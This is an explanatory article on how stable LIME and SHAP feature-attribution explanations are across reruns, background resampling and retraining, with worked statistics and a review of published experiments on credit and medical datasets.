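# Stability of post hoc explanations across reruns and resampling, and why explaining an explanation adds error

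## What post hoc explanations are and how their stability is measured

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The model may be a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, too large for a person to read directly. For models that work on tables of data, the explanation is usually a set of attribution scores, which measure how much each input feature contributed to an output. An input feature is a variable given to the model, such as an applicant's income or the duration of a loan. Users mostly look at how the scores rank the features, and often only at the top few.

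In US lending, the features an explanation ranks highest can carry legal weight. A creditor who refuses an application must send the consumer a notice with the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses proposals to generate those reasons with explanation methods. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose application a credit-risk model refuses with high confidence. One run of the explanation method ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and application differs only in the method's random sampling, but it ranks savings status, checking account status and credit history highest. Alice might respond to the first list by asking for a smaller loan, and to the second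 by building up her savings before applying again.

Stability is the degree to which explanations from repeated runs agree. Alice's two lists do not agree on any of their top three entries. Instability also arises in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers look inside a network for learned features (directions in its internal activations) and circuits (small subnetworks that supposedly carry out one behaviour). The basic ideas are easiest to see in LIME and SHAP, two methods for scoring input features.

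### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains any classifier by approximating it near one input with a linear model that a person can read.

The method first rewrites the input x as a set of components that are present (1) or absent (0), such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It makes perturbed copies by keeping a random selection of the components and dropping the rest, and runs the original model f on each copy z. Each copy receives a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original:

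$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. LIME then looks for the linear function g with the smallest weighted squared error over all the copies,

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where z′ is the present-or-absent version of z. The coefficients of g are the attribution scores. To keep the list short, LIME first selects K components with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and fits the final coefficients to those K alone.

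A second run of LIME draws different copies, so it fits its line to different data. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this by running LIME 100 times on single data points and counting how often it selected each input feature. The selection changed from run to run for models trained on synthetic data, but LIME chose the same three words every time for one newsgroup message about cryptography. The weighting therefore doesn't guarantee stability in general, and a user can't tell from a single run whether another run would select different features.

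### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a profit among the members of a team. Applied to a model, the team members are the d input features, forming the set D, and v(S) is the model's output when only the input features in the subset S are known. Such a subset is a coalition. The Shapley value of input feature i is a weighted average of the change that i brings when it joins each coalition that lacks it:

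$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

For example, a model might use two input features, income and debt, and give an applicant a refusal probability of 0.80. Its output might be 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with income alone and 0.40 with debt alone. Income then adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. Debt adds 0.10 or 0.30, which averages to 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, the difference between the outputs with neither feature known and with both.

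Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. They considered all explanations that break an output into a base value plus one term per input feature, and proved that only the Shapley values satisfy three requirements. The terms must add up to the model's output. An absent input feature must get zero. And if a model changes so that an input feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall. They also showed that a LIME-style regression returns the Shapley values if one drops the penalty on complexity and weights each coalition z′, out of d input features, by

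$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

This version is called Kernel SHAP. The uniqueness proof covers the definition of the values, but a program that estimates them has to sample, and it can do so in two places.

One is the choice of coalitions. Their number doubles with every added input feature, so estimators usually evaluate only some of them. Hwang and colleagues allowed Kernel SHAP at most 1,024 coalitions, a common kind of limit. That covers every coalition for a dataset with ten input features, but the German Credit data behind Alice's case has 16 features and so 65,536 coalitions.

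The other is the background sample. Most models can't run with blanks, so SHAP fills in the absent input features with values from other rows of data and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{b \in E} f\bigl(x_S,\, b_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here E is the background sample, x_S holds the applicant's own values for the input features in S, and the row b supplies the rest. Different background rows can give different averages. If a new background sample moved the output for income alone from 0.50 to 0.42, and for debt alone from 0.40 to 0.48, the Shapley values in the example would become 0.22 for income and 0.28 for debt. Their total would stay the same, but debt would now rank first.

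*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms by how they handle these two steps. Some avoid sampling coalitions by using the structure of a particular kind of model. For example, interventional TreeSHAP computes exact values for tree ensembles, given a background sample. Rerunning it with the same background rows therefore gives the same values, though using different rows can change them.

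### Explaining one prediction or a whole model

Alice's list is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction. A bank auditing its credit model would want a global ranking of what matters across all applicants. The common way to build one is to average the absolute values of local scores over many rows of evaluation data, since positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. SP-LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, instead picks a small set of representative predictions and shows their explanations together.

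Averaging over thousands of rows removes much of the random error if the errors in different rows are independent. They aren't independent when every row shares one background sample, because an unusual sample pushes many scores in the same direction. A global ranking also depends on which rows are averaged.

### What can change between two runs

"Running it again" can therefore mean several different experiments.

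| Redrawn between runs | What it affects | Same model? |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer seed | The random numbers behind LIME's perturbed copies or SHAP's coalitions | Yes |
| Background sample | The rows SHAP uses to fill in absent input features | Yes |
| Training seed | The model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data | No |
| Training data | The rows the model learns from | No |
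| Evaluation data | The rows over which a global ranking averages | Yes |

Researchers often redraw the training data with the bootstrap, repeating the analysis on datasets drawn with replacement from the original, so that some rows appear more than once and others are left out.

When the model stays the same, any change in the explanation of a given input comes from the explanation procedure. After retraining, the old and new explanations may differ and both be correct, because two models of equal accuracy can rely on different input features.

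Studies don't always separate these sources. Hwang and colleagues use the explainer seed to select background rows, and they warn that the corresponding setting in Kernel SHAP doesn't control all of the coalition sampling. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint on rankings of correlated input features, compares two setups. When 50 models were trained on the same rows and explained on one fixed test set, 23% of pairs of input features had an unstable order. When each model had a new split into training and test rows, 37% did. The preprint attributes the difference to evaluation data, but a new split also changes the training rows, which may explain part of the difference.

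An experiment can't detect variation from a source it holds fixed, so its result can depend on what it redraws. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset, with the same background data for both methods. On two of their four datasets, SHAP's scores were identical across runs to decimal precision. Hwang and colleagues redrew the background rows and found frequent changes in SHAP's top three features. The two studies also used different datasets and models, but their results don't contradict each other.

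### Stability, robustness and faithfulness

The literature uses "stability" to mean either that repeated runs give similar explanations or that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Many authors use the second meaning. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), for instance, lists a test named "Stability for Slight Variations" that compares the explanation of an input with that of a slightly altered copy. Robustness is the better word for this second property. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, calls the first property consistency and the second continuity.

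An explanation method can be stable across reruns but not across neighbouring inputs, or the reverse. If a model refuses everyone with an income below 30,000, applicants at 29,990 and 30,010 may deserve quite different explanations, and a deterministic method will give each applicant the same explanation on every run. Conti and colleagues note a related objection, that robustness tests tend to rely on the model behaving alike on neighbouring inputs. Rerun tests don't rely on this, since the input stays the same. DFKI, the German research centre behind the *Unifying VXAI* review, points out in its online catalogue of metrics that rerun tests matter only for nondeterministic methods. This is true when only the explainer's seed changes, but a deterministic method can still give a new ranking when the background sample or training data changes.

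Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model actually computes. Its relation to stability is the relation between two kinds of error in statistics. If φ is the correct score and φ̂ the estimate from one run, the expected squared error splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi - \phi)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi] - \phi\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Reruns reveal the variance but not the bias. Chen and colleagues classify estimators by both properties, and some estimators have only one of them. Path-dependent TreeSHAP has no variance but is a biased estimate of the quantity it targets. IME, an early method that samples coalitions, is unbiased but has variance, so the average of many runs approaches the correct value even though any single run may be wrong.

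A method that returned "income, debt, age" for every applicant and every model would be perfectly stable but worthless. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a test that detects such a method by randomising the model's weights and generating the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned.

Zhang and colleagues generated data with eight input features. A decision tree sorted the cases into six groups, and within each group only three features determined the label. For some groups, LIME was strongly biased towards the features that the tree used for sorting. In one such group, LIME identified the three features that determined the label only when the sampling width was made ten times smaller. More runs at the default width would have increased confidence in the wrong list. The correct features are known for the data, but the random forest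 that LIME explained may have learned them imperfectly. Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem with SHAP. When they compressed the background data to cluster centres, reruns agreed closely, but the rankings often differed from those computed with the full training set. They are cautious about calling this an error, because a compressed background also defines a different Shapley value.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than stability because the correct scores are usually unknown and the available criteria conflict. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two criteria that delete parts of the input. Sufficiency is how much the model's score falls when only the selected input features remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when those features are deleted, and a large fall is good. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a past default or a bankruptcy, and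 an applicant has both. An explanation that lists only the default does perfectly on sufficiency but scores zero on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Stability is easier to test because it doesn't require a correct answer for comparison, but this also limits what a good result can establish.

### Measures of agreement

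Spearman correlation compares two whole rankings. For n items without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where δ_i is the difference between the two ranks of item i. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, with an average of 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose run A gives five input features the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and run B gives them the ranks 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. The differences are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0 in size, their squares sum to 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

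Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked items in each run. It is the Jaccard index of the two sets, which is the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the example, run A's top three are the first, second and third input features, and run B's are the first, fourth and second. They share two of four distinct features, so the top-3 overlap is 0.5. Top-3 overlap ignores order within the top three and can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

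A correlation of 0.7 looks like better agreement than an overlap of 0.5, though both describe the same pair of runs. Two random rankings of five items have an average top-3 overlap of 0.46, so 0.5 is almost no evidence of agreement. With 16 items, the chance level drops to 0.12, and an overlap of 0.5 is much stronger evidence. Hwang and colleagues account for chance by comparing observed disagreement with simulated rankings that scatter around a common order. They also use rank-biased overlap, which averages the share of common items over the top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the early places.

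Other measures use the scores themselves. The Euclidean distance between two lists of scores gives the overall size of the change, but the top-ranked item can change even when the distance is small. The coefficient of variation measures how much one score varies over many runs, and is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. Scores of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 have a coefficient of 10%. Scores of −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 have the same spread but a coefficient of 200%, so the measure is not very informative for input features with scores near zero.

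The intraclass correlation (ICC) sets the variation between the objects under study against the variation between runs. In its simplest form,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The objects can be applicants or input features. "Between" is the variance of their true scores, and "within" is the variance of one object's score across runs. If income scores for three applicants are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in one run and 0.12, 0.18 and 0.32 in the next, the estimated ICC is 0.98. If the scores are instead 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 in the first run and 0.21, 0.18 and 0.23 in the second, each still changes by 0.02, but the estimated ICC is only 0.40 because the applicants' scores are much closer together.

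Conti and colleagues turn that comparison of gap and noise into a measure called k-stability. They estimate the distribution of each input feature's score over repeated runs and count how far down the ranking these distributions remain clearly separated. A k-stability of 2 means that the order of the top two features is dependable, but a different feature could easily rank third on the next run.

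## Why a small change in scores can reorder a ranking

Attribution scores vary continuously but ranks change in whole steps, so when two input features have nearly equal scores, a small error in either score can swap their ranks. Swaps are more common when the gap between the scores is small relative to the noise in them.

### The probability that two scores swap

Suppose input feature j has a higher true score than input feature k, and call the gap between them Δ. Each run of the explanation method returns both scores with some random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the difference between the two estimates is also normal. Its mean is Δ and its variance is s² + s² = 2s². A run reverses the order whenever this difference comes out negative, which has the probability

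$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If two true scores are 0.10 and 0.09 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between the estimates has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.014. A run reverses the order when the difference falls more than 0.71 standard deviations below its mean, which happens with probability p of about 24%. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them reverses the order, which has probability 2p(1 − p), or about 36%. The noise is only about a tenth of either score, so a user who checked the scores one at a time would probably consider both well estimated.

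Taking four times as many samples halves the standard deviation and lowers the reversal rate to about 8%, so two runs disagree about 14% of the time. With sixteen times as many samples, a run reverses the order only 0.2% of the time. Averaging several runs has the same effect as taking more samples, and six runs are enough here to bring the reversal rate below 5%. Closer scores require many more samples, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed for the same reliability.

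A published "flip rate" can mean either the share of runs with the less common order (the 24%) or the share of pairs of runs that disagree (the 36%). *The Attribution Impossibility* uses the term for both. Both rates reach 50% when the true scores are equal, but the second is larger whenever the true scores differ and there is some noise.

The reversal rate also depends on whether the errors are independent. An error that raises both scores equally does not change their order. SHAP errors tend to move in opposite directions because the scores must add up to a fixed total, so an overestimate for one input feature must be offset by underestimates for others. For m scores with equal variance and a fixed total, the preprint derives a variance of 2s²m/(m − 1) for the difference between any two. With only two input features, this doubles the variance and raises the reversal rate in the example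 from 24% to 31%. With 16 input features, as in the German Credit data, the rate is 25%, close to the 24% for independent errors.

A normal distribution approximates the errors in a score reasonably well when the score averages many random draws, but poorly when the score is either zero or some fixed amount. The latter can happen when a Lasso step keeps an input feature in some runs and drops it in others. In that case it is better to count how often each order occurs.

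### More input features in the same range

To calculate k-stability, Conti and colleagues compare the score distributions of two input features at a time. They take the area that lies under both curves, divide it by the area that lies under at least one, and subtract the result from 1. The measure d is therefore 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, it becomes

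$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2s}$$

The scores of 0.10 and 0.09 have a separation of 0.55, below the 0.9 that Conti and colleagues require before they treat an order as dependable. Under the normal formula, a separation of 0.9 requires a gap between the scores of about 2.7 times the noise. Even with that gap, a single run reverses the order about 3% of the time.

This is why a longer list of input features tends to have a less stable ranking. If n scores are spread evenly over a range R, neighbouring scores are R/(n − 1) apart, so adding features within the same range makes the gaps smaller. The table applies both formulas to scores between 0 and 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

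| Input features | Gap between neighbours | Separation d | Chance that a run reverses a given pair of neighbours | Expected number of reversed neighbours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 21 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 41 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 24% | 9.6 |

The last column rises fastest because adding features increases the number of neighbouring pairs and also makes the order of each pair less reliable. With 11 input features, nearly every run returns the correct order. With 41, a typical run puts about ten neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, even though the individual scores are no noisier.

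Conti and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with known coefficients. As they increased the number of input features with coefficients between 0 and 0.4, fewer of the top ranks remained reliable. They also trained random forests on data with five or ten input features and ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 cases. Narrowing the range of the true coefficients from 0.4–1 to 0.8–1 made the rankings less stable, and rankings were generally less stable with ten features than with five.

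Real scores need not stay in a fixed range, but SHAP's fixed total tends to keep them in one, because additional input features must share the same sum unless positive and negative scores cancel. The noise might shrink in proportion to the scores, leaving the ratio between them unchanged, but this isn't guaranteed, particularly if the limit on coalitions stays the same.

Real scores are also rarely spaced evenly. A few large scores at the top may keep their order while the many small ones below them often swap places. The stability of a top-k list depends on the gap between the last item included and the first one left out, so a longer list can be more stable than a shorter one. On a customer churn dataset, Conti and colleagues found that LIME's top six input features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of cases, but its top four in only about 30%.

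They acknowledge that their separation measure can be high when two input features have the same average score but different amounts of noise, because it compares whole distributions. If one feature's standard deviation is 20 times the other's, their formula gives a separation of 0.94. This passes the threshold of 0.9, even though each feature ranks above the other in half of the runs.

### What more sampling can fix

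The swap formula treats all noise alike, but the effect of more computation depends on the source of the noise. Monte Carlo error comes from using a limited number of random draws, such as SHAP's coalitions or LIME's perturbed copies. Its standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. For SHAP, this error disappears once the program has evaluated every coalition.

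A new background sample has a different effect because, as Hwang and colleagues point out, it changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. Let φ_E be the exact Shapley value under the background sample E, and φ* the exact value under the full training data. The error of an estimate φ̂ then has two parts:

$$\hat\phi - \phi^* = (\hat\phi - \phi_E) + (\phi_E - \phi^*)$$

Using more coalitions reduces only the first part. The earlier example used all four coalitions of income and debt, so the first part was zero, but the new background sample still reversed the order of the two features.

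If the background rows are a random draw from the training data, a larger draw brings φ_E closer to φ*. The second part therefore behaves like ordinary sampling error, but only more background rows will reduce it, and these can add a lot of computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases from a credit dataset with 100 background rows. That run already covered every coalition, so any further gain in precision would have to come from more background rows. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 400 rows would take about four days.

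More sampling does not remove differences caused by drawing backgrounds from different populations. Suppose one bank compares a refused applicant with all past applicants, and another compares her with approved applicants only. The two banks may rank her income differently even if both calculate their scores exactly, because the scores are relative to different groups.

### The collinearity theorem

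Correlated input features can change a ranking even when the explanation method makes no error. Suppose a dataset contains each applicant's monthly and annual income, and the annual figure is always twelve times the monthly one. After standardisation, the two columns are identical. A model that gives monthly income a weight of 0.7 and annual income 0.3 therefore makes the same prediction for every applicant as a model with the weights swapped. A correct explanation would rank monthly income first for the first model and annual income first for the second.

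*The Attribution Impossibility* builds a theorem on this kind of case. It is a preprint by three independent researchers, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, and it concerns global rankings of input features. It defines three properties that a ranking might have:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places j above k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model in the class under study.
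- A ranking is complete if it puts every pair of input features in some order, without ties.

The theorem has one premise, which the preprint calls the Rashomon property. For any two input features j and k in a correlated group, the model class must contain one model that scores j higher and another that scores k higher. If this holds, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

No complete ranking can be both stable and faithful if model f scores input feature j above k and model f′ scores k above j. A complete ranking must place one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must place the same one first for both models. If that feature is j, the ranking is unfaithful to f′, and if it is k, the ranking is unfaithful to f.

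This reasoning is valid, so the theorem's importance depends on whether its definitions and premise fit real cases. The definition of stability is very demanding. A lender explaining one deployed model doesn't need a ranking that also fits models it never deployed. According to the preprint, a fixed procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking, and the conflict arises when someone retrains the model or compares it with another. The theorem doesn't apply to Alice's two lists, because both came from the same model.

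The premise is also weaker than the word "collinearity" suggests. It doesn't require the two models to be equally accurate, so a single badly trained model with an unusual order could satisfy it. The proof also doesn't use the correlation between j and k.

A separate theorem in the preprint gives conditions under which equally accurate models rank j and k in opposite orders. Suppose that swapping j and k leaves the joint distribution of the inputs and the outcome unchanged, and that for every model in the class, the class also contains the version with j and k swapped. The swapped version has the same expected loss as the original, but with the scores of j and k swapped. Any model that favours j therefore has an equally accurate counterpart that favours k. The argument is sound, but it requires j and k to be exactly interchangeable, which is a much stronger condition than correlation.

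Input features can be interchangeable without being correlated, but correlation affects how much accuracy a model loses by favouring one of them. The preprint considers all linear models with standardised inputs whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum. Among these models, the largest possible difference between the weights on features j and k is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. This difference is ten times as large at a correlation of 0.99 as at zero correlation.

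Even if both twins exist, a user will see the ranking change only if training produces both. The preprint argues that a random training procedure with no built-in preference will produce each order half the time. One step of the argument assumes that the two scores are almost never exactly equal, and the preprint calls its proof of that step informal. Its own experiments include an exception in which XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, gave identical rankings with 50 different seeds when it used all rows and columns for every tree.

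Even highly correlated features may not be exactly interchangeable. In data from the lending platform Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much. It is unclear how large such a difference must be to prevent reversals. For a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients that differ by 0.2, the preprint reports a reversal rate of 48% in one simulation and zero in another, without explaining the discrepancy.

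### What the machine-checked proof covers

The preprint checks its results with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step of a formal proof. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The preprint's bounds on how unequal the scores of correlated input features become also rely on axioms about how particular models behave.

The bound for gradient boosting is an example. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, and each tree corrects the errors left by the ones before it. If features j and k carry much of the same information, whichever the first tree uses will account for most of it, leaving less for the other to explain in later trees. With a new seed, the other might come first. The preprint expresses this as axioms about how often the trees split on each feature, and it assumes that scores are proportional to the number of splits. The feature used first then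 scores 1/(1 − ρ²) times as high as the other, or about 5.3 times at a correlation ρ of 0.9.

In the preprint's simulations at that correlation, the actual ratio of splits was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. Lean can check that the predicted ratio follows from the axioms, but not that real trees obey them. The preprint describes its quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

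The preprint's result for Lasso is harder to defend. It assumes that a Lasso model keeps exactly one input feature from each correlated group, so it concludes that the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation. But with unlimited data, the Lasso objective has a single minimum for two interchangeable input features whose correlation is below 1. The two weights must be equal at that minimum by symmetry, so the ratio is 1 unless the penalty sets both to zero.

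The core theorem still holds, so one of the properties has to be given up, and the preprint recommends giving up completeness. Its method averages the scores over many retrained models and reports a tie when the difference between two averages is too small to distinguish from chance. If two input features are truly interchangeable, a tie also accurately describes what such models learn on average. It may still misdescribe the model that refused Alice, which could rely heavily on one of the two features.

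### What unlimited data would settle

The duplicated income columns are an example of non-identifiability, where no amount of data can determine the answer. Every applicant has the same value in both columns, so the data can't show which column deserves the larger weight. A modeller could add a penalty that favours equal weights, but the equal weights would then come from the penalty rather than the data. Estimator noise is different because there is a definite answer, and estimates approach it as the data grow.

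Strong correlation alone usually belongs with estimator noise. In a linear regression on two standardised input features with correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between their estimated weights is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j - \hat\beta_k) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome and n is the number of training rows. With σ² = 1, a correlation of 0.9 and 2,000 rows, the standard deviation is 0.1. If the true weights also differ by 0.1, a newly trained model reverses their order about 16% of the time. With 8,000 rows, the rate drops to about 2%. A correlation of 0.99 would require ten times as many rows for the same precision, but the order would still become clear eventually.

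In linear regression, the estimated weights of two interchangeable input features with a correlation below 1 converge to the same value as the sample grows. Chance decides their order in any finite sample, but in the limit they tie. The preprint's claim that their ranking remains random even with infinite data and perfect estimates is therefore misleading in this case.

The claim is more plausible for gradient boosting. If the first tree chooses at random between two interchangeable input features, and that feature keeps an advantage in later trees, then the two features' scores can differ considerably in every model, however large the dataset is. More data would show that the two are equally informative, but each new model could still favour one.

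A true tie is hard to tell from a small gap by retraining. According to the preprint, a standard significance test needs about 5.7σ²/Δ² models to detect a gap of Δ two times out of three, where σ here means the standard deviation of the score difference across models. If σ is ten times Δ, the test needs about 570 models. When a handful of retrained models disagree about an order, the scores may be truly tied or separated by a small gap.

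Theory doesn't determine how large these effects are in practice. The swap formula needs the gap and the noise as inputs, and both depend on the dataset, the model and the computing budget. The collinearity theorem shows only that models with opposite orders exist, not how often ordinary training produces them. In the preprint's experiments, that frequency ranged from zero to almost half the time.

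## Experiments that rerun the explainer on an unchanged model

Early reports of unstable explanations concerned LIME. Zhang and colleagues published their 100-run test in 2019, and Visani and colleagues later proposed two measures of agreement between repeated runs in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2022). According to a summary by Hwang and colleagues, one measures how consistently the runs select the same input features, and the other how closely their coefficients agree. Two runs can score high on the first measure and low on the second if they select the same features but weight them very differently. More recent experiments have found the same problem in SHAP.

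### Five runs of SHAP on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues trained models on German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (about 46,000 people from a US census survey) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). The models were decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a basic neural network and the FT-Transformer, which applies the transformer design of language models to tables.

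They then held each trained model fixed and explained every case in a test set five times. Each run drew 100 new background rows, the number that SHAP's own tutorials commonly use. Five runs make ten pairs, so the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit gave 90,000 comparisons per model. Top-3 disagreement was highest with the FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | Input features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs of runs with a different leading feature | Cases where the five runs did not all agree on the leading feature |
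|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the two small datasets, most of the changes happened below first place. The input feature with the highest average score over the five runs ranked first in about 96–97% of individual runs. A refused applicant would nearly always see the same main reason, but the second or third reason would often change. On Give Me Some Credit, even the main reason was unreliable, because the top feature ranked first in only 70% of runs.

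Longer lists of top features changed more often. On German Credit, the top two changed in 14% of comparisons, the top three in 26% and the top five in 46%, averaged over four ways of choosing background rows.

Alice's case, also from this experiment, is far from typical. Over five runs, her savings status ranked from first to fourth, her credit history from third to eleventh, and her number of existing credits from second to eleventh. No feature reached her top three in more than three of the five runs. In the median German Credit case, three features reached the top three in at least four runs. Most applicants in that dataset would therefore get a fairly consistent list, but a single run doesn't show whether an applicant is an exception.

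Explanations were much less stable on a heart rhythm disorder dataset with 278 input features. Hwang and colleagues set SHAP to return ten nonzero scores per case. The top feature differed in 34–38% of comparisons, and the top three differed in 78–84%. The limit of 1,024 coalitions covers almost none of the possible coalitions of 278 features, so the sampling of both coalitions and background rows contributed to the instability.

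### Comparison with simulated rankings

For comparison, Hwang and colleagues simulated rankings from the Mallows model, in which each pair of features in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by q. They tried values of q from 0.3 to 0.5 and measured top-3 distance as one minus the top-3 overlap. They used the lowest average distance in the simulations, about 0.3 for German Credit, as the threshold for counting a real pair of runs as a disagreement.

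Replacing just one feature in the top three gives a distance of 0.5, so any change exceeds this threshold. The 24% to 49% of comparisons "above the randomised reference" are therefore the comparisons in which the top three changed.

With q at 0.3, the Mallows formula gives two simulated rankings a 57% chance of having different top threes. SHAP's top three was steadier than that on all four datasets, even with the FT-Transformer, so the results don't mean that SHAP is less stable than a random process. The simulation is more useful for finding unusual cases. Simulated rankings disagreed at least as much as Alice's only 0.2% of the time, but at least as much as those in the median German Credit case 68% of the time.

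With ordinary distance between the lists of scores, by contrast, the share of comparisons above the reference rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Hwang and colleagues correctly conclude that distance can hide changes in ranking, but the reference for distance was also much more lenient. It is the typical distance between two random divisions of a total score of 0.4 among the input features. For ten features, their formula gives a reference of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, scores based on 100 random background rows were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from scores based on the full training data. These distances are less than a tenth of the reference, so a rate of 0% was almost guaranteed.

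The figures for the leading feature are more informative because they don't depend on a threshold. On Give Me Some Credit, errors of about 0.01 changed the leading feature in 43% of comparisons, as expected from the swap argument when the highest scores are close together.

### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of uncertain predictions, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, to those of confident predictions, with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, but the top features also changed for confident ones. On Give Me Some Credit, confident predictions had the less stable rankings for several model classes. Alice also received contradictory lists for a confident prediction, a 94% probability of being a bad risk.

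Hwang and colleagues suggest that some confident predictions have small scores for every feature, so the gaps between the scores are also small. This is plausible for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. A confident prediction that someone will pay is close to the average prediction, and SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the two. When that small difference is divided among ten features, small errors can easily reorder them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and the two groups of borrowers may also differ in other ways.

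### Fixed and redrawn background rows

The explainer seed did not fully control which coalitions SHAP sampled, but this mainly affects German Credit and the heart rhythm data. The other three datasets have at most ten input features, so SHAP evaluated every coalition instead of sampling. Because the model was fixed, the changes on those datasets can only have come from the background rows.

In the 50-run test by Conti and colleagues, the two datasets with identical SHAP scores were Diabetes and a customer churn dataset. That test used the same background throughout, unlike the experiments of Hwang and colleagues. Both studies appear to use the same diabetes data, from women of Pima heritage, which makes it easier to check whether the background explains the difference.

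| Experiment | Background rows | Coalitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, random forest (Conti and colleagues) | Same in every run | Number not stated | Identical scores |
| Diabetes, FT-Transformer (Hwang and colleagues) | 100, redrawn | All 256 | Top three changed in 30% of pairs |
| Diabetes, FT-Transformer (Hwang and colleagues) | All 313 training rows | All 256 | Changes rounded to 0% |
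| German Credit, FT-Transformer (Hwang and colleagues) | 100, redrawn | Up to 1,024 of 65,536 | Top three changed in 28% of pairs |
| German Credit, two neural networks (Hwang and colleagues) | All 790 training rows | Up to 1,024 of 65,536 | Top three changed in about 9–13% of pairs |

In the third row, every run on Diabetes uses the whole training set as background, and the disagreement disappears without any change of model class. This is strong evidence that the disagreement came from differences in the background data between runs. The random forest may also have been easier to explain than the FT-Transformer, but this isn't needed to account for the identical scores.

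A fixed background doesn't make SHAP deterministic on every dataset. German Credit has too many coalitions to evaluate within the limit, and some disagreement remained with the full training set as background. Conti and colleagues also found variation on datasets of heart disease and mobile phone prices. The usual versions of these have 13 and 20 input features, which give 8,192 and about a million coalitions, so SHAP probably sampled only some of them.

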